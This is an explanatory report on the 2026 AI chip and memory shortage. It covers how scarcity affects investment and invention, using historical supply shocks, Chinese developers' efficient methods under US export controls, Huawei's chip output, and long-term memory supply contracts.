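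If revenue per chip stays roughly constant, the growth of compute largely determines when remote work is automated. The whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye, which is a hundredth of Erdil's $20 trillion. Revenue would take five years to grow a hundredfold if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and almost eight if it grew 1.8-fold, as it might if cloud companies' cash flow limited spending. In this example, slower compute growth delays the automation of remote work by nearly three years, even if the models are ready on time.

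### How a shortage affects the next investment

In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI was closing Sora, its video generator, while use of its coding assistant surged. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told the magazine that AI companies would rather limit use than raise prices, so that everybody could keep using their products.

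Such limits can reduce the money available for new chips. A customer who pays by the token brings in less revenue as soon as a company restricts use. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same at first, but may leave if the service gets worse. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. When both figures are annualized, that is about 60 percent of its July revenue, so a large loss of sales would soon reduce its ability to pay for more compute unless investors made up the difference.

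High prices, by contrast, shift scarce chips to more valuable work, and the profits attract investment. Epoch AI expects a shortage to make large models more expensive, so that companies reserve them for valuable work such as programming while everyday users switch to smaller ones. But lost sales reduce a developer's budget within months, while a new chip factory takes years to build, so a developer short of chips can fall behind long before high prices lead to more supply.

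Developers can immediately serve more customers by using fewer chips for research. Heim cites reports that research and development used about 60 percent of AI companies' compute. Using all of that compute to serve customers instead would increase serving capacity 2.5-fold, but this would be a one-time gain, and development of the next models would stop.

If Li and Bye's glut arrives instead, the price of running AI will fall and more companies will be able to afford it. AI would then spread faster for a while, but developers would earn less per chip and order fewer, and compute would grow more slowly in the following years.

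## What past supply shocks did to technology

When chips are scarce and expensive, researchers have a stronger reason to look for methods that need fewer of them. Economists call this induced innovation, meaning that when an input is scarce, inventors look for ways to use less of it or replace it. The British economist John Hicks proposed the idea in 1932, writing that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention". Thirty years later the historian H. J. Habakkuk used it to explain why the United States mechanised faster than Britain in the nineteenth century. American workers were scarce and expensive, so employers had more to gain from machines that replaced them.

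### When invention turns to the scarce input

Hicks's argument leaves out the size of the market. An invention that saves an expensive input is worth more per unit saved, but it earns little if few people can still get the input. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) models both a price effect, which draws inventors toward the scarce input, and a market size effect, which draws them toward the abundant one.

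The elasticity of substitution, σ, decides which force is stronger. Let *Z* be the supply of the scarce input relative to the abundant one, *N* the technology for using it relative to the technology for using the other, and *w* its relative price. In the simplest version of the model, once invention has fully adjusted:

*N* ∝ *Z*^(σ−1)

*w* ∝ *Z*^(σ−2)

If σ is below 1, *N* rises as *Z* falls, so inventors find ways to get more out of each unit of the scarce input, but if σ is above 1, they turn to the abundant input instead. The table shows the effect of halving *Z*.

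| σ | Technology for the scarce input, relative to the other | Its relative price before new inventions | Its relative price after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as advanced | 4 times as high | 2.8 times as high |
| 1 | Unchanged | 2 times as high | 2 times as high |
| 2 | Half as advanced | 1.4 times as high | Back to its old level |
| 3 | A quarter as advanced | 1.3 times as high | Half its old level |

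In the last row, inventors have made the abundant input so useful that its price relative to the scarce input ends up higher than before the shortage.

A shortage of new chips could lead AI developers to improve the software for older ones, which can do much of the same work. It may be much harder to substitute research labour for chips, in which case a shortage would also favour methods that use fewer chips.

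### When scarcity speeds up invention as a whole

Inventors can change what they work on without inventing more. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, argues that a shortage of workers increases overall technological progress if better technology makes an additional worker less valuable, for example because a machine takes over the worker's tasks. If better technology makes an additional worker more valuable, a shortage slows progress, since fewer people are left to use each invention. Most standard growth models assume that technology raises the value of workers. In a fully competitive economy where each company chooses its own technology, a slightly smaller workforce doesn't lead to better technology, because companies already use whatever gives them the most output after costs.

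By Acemoglu's condition, a chip shortage would slow the progress of algorithms if better algorithms make an additional chip more valuable, and speed it up if they make an additional chip less valuable. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon is proportional to (*A* × *C*)^0.45, where *A* is the efficiency of algorithms and *C* is training compute. If we measure output by the time horizon, an additional unit of compute adds an amount proportional to *A*^0.45 / *C*^0.55, which rises with *A*. Better algorithms therefore make chips more valuable, so a shortage would slow algorithmic progress. The opposite would hold if people had little use for further gains in ability, because a company with better algorithms could then do everything it wanted with fewer chips.

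### Five shocks from 1861 to 2022

Historical cases can show what inventors did when an input ran short, though the shocks differed greatly in size and length.

| Shock | Supply lost | Time to adapt | Main response | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cotton in Britain, 1861–65 | Most of the cotton from a supplier of 77% of imports | 1 to 3 years | Machines for cleaning Indian cotton | Fell by up to half, recovered soon after the war |
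| Natural rubber in the United States, 1942–45 | 97% | 2 to 3 years | Synthetic rubber, mostly blended with natural | Rubber use still 9% below 1941 in 1944 |
| Rare earths outside China, 2010–15 | 72% cut in China's export quota for half a year | 1 to 5 years | Products that need less rare earth or none | Exports of exposed industries grew faster than those of others |
| Hard disks, 2011 | About a fifth of world capacity | 3 to 4 months at one large plant | Repair of the same factories | Production recovered quickly, prices more slowly |
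| Computer chips, 2020–22 | Little, but demand outgrew supply | About 2 years | Redesigned products and inflated orders | A glut |

### New machines for Indian cotton

The American Civil War cut British mills off from most of their cotton. India was the only other large supplier, but its cotton was hard to clean. The seeds were small and clung to the fibre, and middlemen added dirt or salt water to increase the weight. American saw gins, which removed the seeds, tended to cut the fibres to pieces.

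Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, used British patents to see how inventors responded. The machines that mattered most for Indian cotton were gins, machines that opened and beat the compressed cotton, and carding machines that removed dirt. These three kinds made up 4 to 6 percent of patents for preparing and spinning cotton before the war, and their share rose above 15 percent during it, with a peak in 1863. Their patents roughly tripled relative to those for 19 other kinds of preparing and spinning machinery. To test whether chance could explain this, Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible groups of three among the 22 kinds, and almost none showed as large a rise.

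Simple changes came first. Mills could have new parts fitted to their carding machines, and one manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, took orders to alter at least 1,085 of them during the war. Gins often needed new designs, so patents for them peaked a year or so later. Dobson & Barlow had made no gins before the war and went through four designs in four years.

The new machines seem to have reduced waste. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22 percent of the Indian cotton they bought in 1862 and 15.5 to 17.9 percent by 1866–68. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as one would expect when its share of British imports rose from 17 percent in 1860 to 74 percent in 1862. By 1863 its relative price had returned to the pre-war level, although it was still far more abundant than before. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more abundant relative to American cotton,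 but the quantities were too small to interest inventors, and their relative prices stayed low.

Acemoglu's model predicts this when σ is about 2 or higher. An earlier study put σ for Indian and American cotton at 1.96. Hanlon's own estimates are above 5.5 but very imprecise. Hanlon also accepts another possible explanation, that manufacturers improved these machines because they were building so many of them.

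### Synthetic rubber came late and needed natural rubber

Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut the United States off from nearly all its natural rubber. American output of GR-S, the main synthetic type, then rose from an estimated 3,271 long tons by mid-1942 to 756,000 by 1945, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). (A long ton is slightly more than a tonne.) Many histories call this a miracle.

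*The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026) gives a less flattering account. Chemists already understood GR-S, the American version of a German synthetic rubber, and the basic design of a production programme was ready by November 1940. The country lacked factories, especially for butadiene, a gas that makes up three-quarters of GR-S. Jesse Jones, the official who controlled the money, cancelled the programme in February 1941 because he thought it wasteful. The first butadiene plant did not open until April 1943.

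The planners had also bet on an untested way of making butadiene from petroleum. They didn't add plants that made it from alcohol until after the crisis had begun, but these were simpler to build and made three-quarters of all the butadiene produced by June 1944.

Synthetic rubber was a poor replacement for natural rubber. Manufacturers had to blend the two for almost every product, the blends took up to a third more labour to process, and aircraft tyres couldn't contain any synthetic rubber. By 1944 the new plants were producing plenty of synthetic rubber, but stocks of it piled up unused because there was too little natural rubber to blend with it.

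The shortage also made other industries less efficient. The government imposed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour to save tyres, which made it harder for people to get to work. The 51 synthetic rubber plants took pumps, valves and stainless steel that other war industries needed. According to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, American manufacturers' output from a given amount of labour and capital fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. Field thinks the main cause was the switch to unfamiliar products, and that the rubber shortage made the decline worse.

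The programme laid the foundation for a successful industry after the war, possibly years earlier than companies would have built one themselves. But it was an expensive way to get rubber. Building the synthetic plants and running them for two years cost nearly $2.2 billion, while Field calculates that buying and storing enough natural rubber before the war to replace all the wartime synthetic output would have cost about $780 million.

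### Doing without rare earths

China mined almost all of the world's rare earths when it cut its export quota in July 2010. Prices rose 10-fold to 45-fold, depending on the element. *Market structure and economic sanctions* (Gholz and Hughes, 2021) uses the episode to argue that the cost of such a restriction depends heavily on the market's structure and how buyers and sellers adjust.

New mines and processing plants helped only slowly. Lynas began production in Malaysia in 2013, and the main American mine, Mountain Pass, reopened but soon shut again when its owner went bankrupt. Companies that used rare earths adapted faster. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) ranked industries by how much of each element they needed and how hard it was to replace, then counted patents for using rare earths more efficiently or avoiding them. The Korean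 company Daesung Electric, for example, patented a position sensor without rare earth magnets and gave the price rise as its reason.

Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4 percent more of these patents after 2010. Its yearly export growth also rose by 0.35 percentage points relative to less exposed industries in the same country. Chinese industries, which could still buy rare earths easily, showed no clear increase in either.

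Alfaro and colleagues estimate that σ between rare earths and labour is well below 1 in many industries. As the theory predicts, inventors worked on the substitute in the cotton famine, when σ was well above 1, and mainly on using less of the scarce material in the rare earth crisis. The surge in patents ended after 2015, when China dropped its rare earth quotas.

### Flooded factories and inflated orders

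The Thai floods of 2011 disrupted hard disk production too briefly to redirect much invention. Thailand made 40 to 45 percent of the world's hard disks in the first half of that year, and the floods affected nearly half of that capacity, according to Channel Insider's *Thai Floods Impact Hard Disk Drive, PC Shipments*. Western Digital, a leading manufacturer, resumed production 46 days after its plant flooded and returned to normal capacity a couple of months later, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand's Flood*. *Crisis management*, a case study based on interviews at the company, attributes the recovery partly to its strong cash position.

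Computer makers ran out of drives and shipped fewer machines, which reduced sales of memory chips. Drive prices took longer to recover than production. Supply Chain HQ's *Hard disk drive prices will remain high until 2014* (June 2012) predicted full production within months but high prices for another two years, partly because the leading manufacturers had merged.

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 had a different origin. Carmakers cancelled orders at the start of the pandemic, and chipmakers sold the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics, which people working from home were buying in large numbers. Demand for cars then returned sooner than expected. Short of chips, carmakers left out features, and some rewrote their software to run on whatever chips they could get. Many chip customers also ordered more than they needed.

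An example shows why they did so. Suppose ten companies need 100 chips each, but suppliers can make only 800. If the suppliers fill the same share of every order, each company gets 80. A company that orders 125 gets almost everything it needs, as long as the others don't do the same. Once all ten order 125, each is back to 80 chips, but the suppliers now have orders for 1,250, and the apparent shortfall has grown from 200 to 450. If they build enough factories to fill these orders, a fifth of their capacity will be idle when the companies go back to ordering what they use.

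A chip shortage also gave way to a glut in 2022 and 2023, when demand for phones and computers fell and customers used up the chips they had stored. The shortage encouraged new factories for a time, but the glut made chipmakers cautious and left AI companies with less supply a few years later.

### Why more patents don't prove faster progress

The best evidence from the cotton famine and the rare earth crisis compares technologies or industries that the shock affected strongly with others that it affected less. This comparison is good at detecting a change in the direction of invention, but it doesn't measure total progress well. Suppose two industries each produce 100 inventions a year, and a shortage leads some inventors to move from the less affected industry to the more affected one. If the more affected industry then produces 110 inventions and the other 90, it is 22 percent ahead, although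 the total is still 200, and the same gap could appear even if the total had fallen.

The new patents during the cotton famine may have been a net addition, not a diversion from other work. Hanlon found that patents for other preparing and spinning machinery didn't rise, but doesn't report that they collapsed. But even after the improvements, mills wasted at least 15 percent of their Indian cotton, compared with about 10 percent of cotton from elsewhere. A mill with plenty of American cotton would have had little use for the new machines, and by 1867 their share of patents had fallen back to only 6 percent. Hanlon suggests that mills in India, Japan, China and continental Europe may have benefited most, because they relied more on Indian cotton.

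The rare earth study comes closer to showing that a shortage can help the industries it was meant to hurt. Outside China, productivity and exports grew faster in exposed industries than in others. But when Alfaro and colleagues fitted a model of the whole economy to these results, they found that more invention in one area made invention harder in others, perhaps because the supply of inventors is limited. In that model, the restrictions still leave other countries worse off, although new technology offsets nearly all of the harm.

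Some blockades have had more lasting benefits. Alfaro and colleagues cite Réka Juhász's finding that mechanised cotton spinning grew more in the French regions most affected by the blockade of British trade during the Napoleonic Wars. French spinners gained because the blockade kept out British competitors, whereas an AI developer that can't get chips has lost an input.

### The failures people forget

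People remember the shortages that somebody overcame, so a list of famous cases makes adaptation look easier than it is. The rubber shortage also produced several lesser-known failures. After the fall of Singapore, the American government paid farmers to grow guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. The plant takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of it under before it could yield much. The government also signed agreements with 26 Latin American countries for wild rubber, expecting up to 120,000 long tons in 1944, but got only 32,800. Henry Ford had already spent years trying to grow rubber trees in the Amazon, but leaf blight killed them and the company lost about $20 million.

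Statistical studies reduce this bias because they include technologies and industries that barely responded. They can't remove it, because researchers still choose which shocks to study, and a shortage that permanently shrinks an industry leaves few patents to count.

### What carries over to AI chips

Inventors are more likely to respond to a shortage if they expect it to last. By 1862, some British observers thought American cotton would remain scarcer and more expensive after the Civil War, because they doubted that the South could produce as much without slavery. AI researchers also have reason to expect several more years of scarcity, because chip and memory makers keep telling their customers that shortages will continue.

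Inventors had paid little attention to Indian cotton before 1861, so many simple improvements had not yet been tried. Compute, by contrast, has been one of the largest costs of AI for years, so researchers already had strong reasons to use less of it. A compute shortage strengthens that incentive, but it probably leads to fewer overlooked improvements than the cotton shortage did.

AI researchers also need the scarce input for their experiments, whereas inventors in earlier shortages needed very little of it. An inventor could test a new cotton gin with a few bales, and Daesung Electric needed hardly any rare earths to design a sensor without them.

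Even with synthetic rubber available, most rubber goods still needed some natural rubber. Similarly, a developer can switch from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's, but those also need high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's wafers. If memory is the bottleneck, a new processor design helps only if it does more work with the same amount of memory.

Stockpiling would have been the cheapest remedy for the rubber shortage, but it is less attractive for chips. Natural rubber keeps for three to five years in a warehouse. If performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate, a chip stored for three years provides less than a third of the computing power that the same money would buy in a new one. Stockpiling makes much more sense for the helium and yttrium that chipmakers use.

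The greatest difference is the time needed to replace lost production. Western Digital recovered within months because it was repairing a plant it knew how to run. The United States needed two to three years to build a synthetic rubber industry, even though the chemistry was known and the industry had first claim on many scarce materials. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. A company without such a process would also have to develop one, which takes even TSMC more than five years, and would need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

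British machine makers produced useful inventions within one to three years, and AI researchers can start using a better algorithm within months. If Taiwan's factories were lost, almost all adaptation during the first few years would therefore have to come from using existing chips better.

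## How Chinese developers have fared with fewer chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, while American developers could buy as many as they could find and pay for. This difference is the closest thing to an experiment in which one group of AI developers has less compute. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones on public tests. Efficient methods are part of the reason, but Chinese developers have also used smuggled and rented American chips and learned from rivals with far more compute.

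### What the controls restricted

The controls cover chips above certain performance limits, machines for making advanced chips, and high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China. The H800 was an H100 with slower links to other chips. After new limits barred sales of the H800 to China, Nvidia introduced the H20, which had much less processing power.

| Date | Change in the American rules |
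|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced AI chips need an export licence |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits also cover the H800 |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence (eased in July) |
| January 2026 | Nvidia may sell China the H200, a newer version of the H100 |
| November 2026 | Exporters need a licence if a data centre abroad will rent significant compute to Chinese companies |

Looser American rules didn't always bring China more chips. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Another American rule, described in IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), made H200 exports to China possible. Grunewald estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November.

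Under the November rule, data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s need a licence, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

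China has a severe shortage of AI chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s, including smuggled chips but not those it rented abroad. That was less than a tenth of the world's AI compute, and only slightly more than OpenAI alone could use.

### How DeepSeek trained a model for $5.6 million

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that combined several ways of saving compute and memory.

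A "mixture of experts" reduces the arithmetic for each token by using only some of the model's parameters. In an ordinary model, every token passes through all of them. Most layers of V3 instead contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the eight it scores highest. Every token also passes through one more expert, and the model combines the outputs of all nine. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

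Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter used. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as many, but the real saving is smaller because doing so would also have made the model more capable.

V3 also compresses its attention memory, which matters most when the model serves users. A language model relates each new token to all earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token. Each layer of V3 has 128 attention units, or heads. If every head stored its own key and value, at 128 numbers each, a layer would need 32,768 numbers per token. DeepSeek trained V3 to compress these into 576 numbers, from which every head can recover its key and value. A chip can then hold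 about 57 times as much text in the same memory and has less data to move for each new token.

Low-precision training saves memory and time. Most models were trained with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit ones, which the H800 can process about twice as fast. However, 8 bits can represent at most 256 values. If one number in a long list is very large and the scale is widened to include it, the small ones may be rounded to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale, added up the results at higher precision, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits.

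DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, for 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and salaries. If the final run took a fifth of the project's compute, research and training together would have cost about $28 million. Buying the 2,048 H800s used in the run would have cost about $60 million at the price of an H100.

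### Whether scarcity produced these methods

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that limited access to chips probably pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency. The history of their methods only partly supports this. Google researchers had trained a large mixture-of-experts model by 2017 and one with 1.6 trillion parameters by 2021, before the controls. Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed 8-bit formats for AI training in 2022. DeepSeek developed its own method of compressing attention memory, but it might have done so without a shortage, because companies with plenty of chips also want to serve more users per chip.

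V3's overall efficiency was also fairly close to the general trend. It needed about a sixth as much training compute as GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. If algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, matching GPT-4 should have taken about a ninth as much compute by then. V3 was more capable than the original GPT-4, so its true gain was larger than sixfold, but the comparison doesn't suggest that scarcity made progress several times faster.

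The controls more clearly caused DeepSeek's work to cope with slow links between chips. Experts sit on different chips, so the chips constantly exchange data. The H800's links were slow only because of American rules. DeepSeek allowed each token to visit experts on at most four servers and timed the transfers to happen while the chips were calculating. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited DeepSeek to ask its engineers for technical advice. The engineers suggested changes to Nvidia's chip design to ease a bottleneck in moving data, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), a Chinese news report.

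Other Chinese developers have also designed models around their hardware. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Ryan Cunningham (2026) concludes that the claim is technically feasible. Meituan's chips had little memory, so it divided the work among them in six ways and arranged them in groups with fast internal links. It says this arrangement increased training speed by about 30 percent. A company with better chips would need this method much less.

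### What a shortage still costs

DeepSeek has described compute as a limit. In 2024 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the ban on advanced chips, rather than money, was the company's problem. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in late 2025, it wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

According to a leaked transcript of his July 2026 meeting with investors, Liang said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, but estimates that replacing one Nvidia GB300 for training takes eight to ten Huawei chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

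China's largest data centres are also much smaller than America's. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips it probably contained. They put its computing capacity at about 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed the Huawei site.

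Horinger is also growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. The site's computing equipment needs about 2,100 watts per H100 equivalent, while an actual H100 needs 1,700 watts including cooling. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use is less of a problem than the chip shortage.

The models themselves are much closer in capability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and most of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025 and averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that China would probably match American models that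 year but remain behind in total compute.

The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If the leading models improve twice as fast as before, a four-month lag means twice as large a gap. The comparison also leaves out stronger models that American companies haven't released.

Still, four months is a short lag for such a large difference in compute. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needed about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, which is close to what GPT-4 needed in 2023 and about a twentieth of the total for Grok 4. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a twentyfold gap amounts to almost two years of growth. Cunningham had to guess how much data Moonshot used, and the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which took a large share of Grok 4's compute. But even a tenfold gap would amount to more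 than a year. Chinese developers must therefore have made up for much of the missing compute in other ways.

### Chips and answers from abroad

Chinese developers got some American chips despite the controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's AI compute. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made one estimate from court cases and press reports about chips that had left legal supply chains, and another from the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals. The two roughly agree, but nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

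Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, equivalent in power use to nearly 900,000 H100s. They note that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports shipping there. This gap includes ordinary servers, which are legal, and goods that pass through Malaysia and other countries, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first sends them. Their firm sells more detailed data to subscribers, and outsiders can't check the full calculation.

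Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, which was generally legal if the owner wasn't Chinese. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. The rented share is especially uncertain because cloud companies don't publish how much compute they provide to Chinese customers (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*).

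Access to Nvidia chips matters most for the best Chinese models. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency began mapping the legal rental of Nvidia chips overseas after Moonshot released Kimi K3. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

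The November rule could worsen the shortage. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

Developers can also train a model on answers from a stronger one, a method called distillation. The developer then has to generate fewer attempts in reinforcement learning, so it benefits from compute its rival has already used. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

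In a worldwide shortage, the leading developers would also have fewer chips, so they would produce fewer new models and discoveries for others to learn from. China's record shows that a developer can follow closely with much less compute, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast the leaders could advance with as little.

### Who benefits from efficient methods

A chip shortage in China could bring transformative AI nearer because DeepSeek publishes its methods, and American companies can use them on far larger numbers of chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, a method that doubles efficiency is worth about three months of progress. But if American companies would have found an equally good method a month later anyway, they gain at most a month. Chinese researchers might also have published more useful methods if they had been able to run more experiments.

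The controls can also help American developers by leaving them more chips. When sales of H200 chips to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved the TSMC manufacturing capacity it had reserved for those chips to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered, according to CNAS. If Chinese companies would otherwise buy a tenth of the world's AI chips, keeping those chips out of China would leave everyone else with 11 percent more. That equals about six weeks of growth if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The real gain is smaller because Chinese companies still get to use some of the chips through smuggling and rental.

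### Huawei and a second supply chain

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company, but far fewer than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the difference at roughly 25-fold.

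Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production, as the expected output for 2026 shows.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Probable source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About two-fifths of the computing power in these chips depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The 910C also relied on logic dies from TSMC. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and it chose smaller dies, probably because SMIC's process produces more defects. As a result, the 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, compared with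 three-quarters for the 910C.

These chips are already useful for running models. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). The system already serves large numbers of users. On the 950DT, with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, it generates about 138 tokens a second for a single user, according to 凤凰网. Cunningham calculated in the summer that 16,000 Ascend chips, mostly running the earlier V4 Flash, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, more than the estimated 3 to 10 trillion that DeepSeek's paid services needed.

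Training is harder, as Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. DeepSeek used Ascend chips for part of V4's training, but there is no evidence that it used them for the initial pretraining. LongCat shows that Chinese chips can complete a large pretraining run, although it performs well below the leading models. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to pretrain a model like Kimi K3, while the same number of GB300s could do it in about five. The software for Chinese chips is also less reliable and less well documented, which is one reason Epoch AI expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them (*Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*).

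US export controls have probably sped up the development of software for Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek's engineers would have had much less reason to adapt their tools to Ascend if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. But China was building a chip industry before the controls, and its own limits on imports of Nvidia's H20 also created demand for Huawei's chips.

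In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China had outgrown its production (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Even if Huawei doubled its expected 2026 output, the increase would equal only about two weeks of Nvidia's production. Restrictions on lithography machines will probably keep SMIC from making chips denser than a 5-nanometre process allows until at least the end of the decade. The controls have given Chinese companies a stronger reason to build a second supply chain while denying them some of the equipment they need for it.

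## Whether shortages make developers race harder

During the memory shortage of 2026, AI companies and their cloud suppliers began reserving memory chips up to five years ahead. Each reservation leaves fewer chips for rivals, which gives them a reason to order even earlier. But a shortage can also reduce competition, because fewer companies can afford to take part. A leader with plenty of chips may also feel safe enough to slow down, since its rivals would have to wait years for new factories.

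### Five-year contracts for memory

Memory makers and their customers used to renegotiate prices every quarter or season. In 2026 all three big makers moved much of their output to long-term contracts. The Korean news report *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (Park, 2026) compares the terms, and another, *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (Kwon, 2026), gives SK Hynix's figures for October.

| Maker | Sales under long contracts | Length | Buyers' guarantee |
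|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Plans for 60–70% of DRAM and flash capacity | Five years, extended by a year every year | Advance payments |
| SK Hynix | Over half of 2027–28 capacity, to 14 customers | Usually five years | Deposits |
| Micron | 16 contracts, 14 of them worth at least $100 billion together | Mostly 2026 to 2030 | $18 billion in deposits, $4 billion in letters of credit |

Micron's contracts require customers to pay for memory even if they don't take it. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the contracts also set a minimum price and a maximum close to the market price of spring 2026. Even at the minimum price, Micron expects a higher profit margin than in the best quarter of any earlier boom.

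Some customers went much further than a deposit and offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, but the company was wary, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026). It already had plenty of cash, and it feared that such deals would tie it to particular buyers and oblige it to sell to them at lower prices. It also had almost no spare capacity to offer in return.

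AI developers are also buying further up the supply chain. In June, Anthropic signed a contract with Micron for memory and storage, and Micron invested in Anthropic (Reuters' *Micron, Anthropic sign AI infrastructure supply agreement* (2026)).

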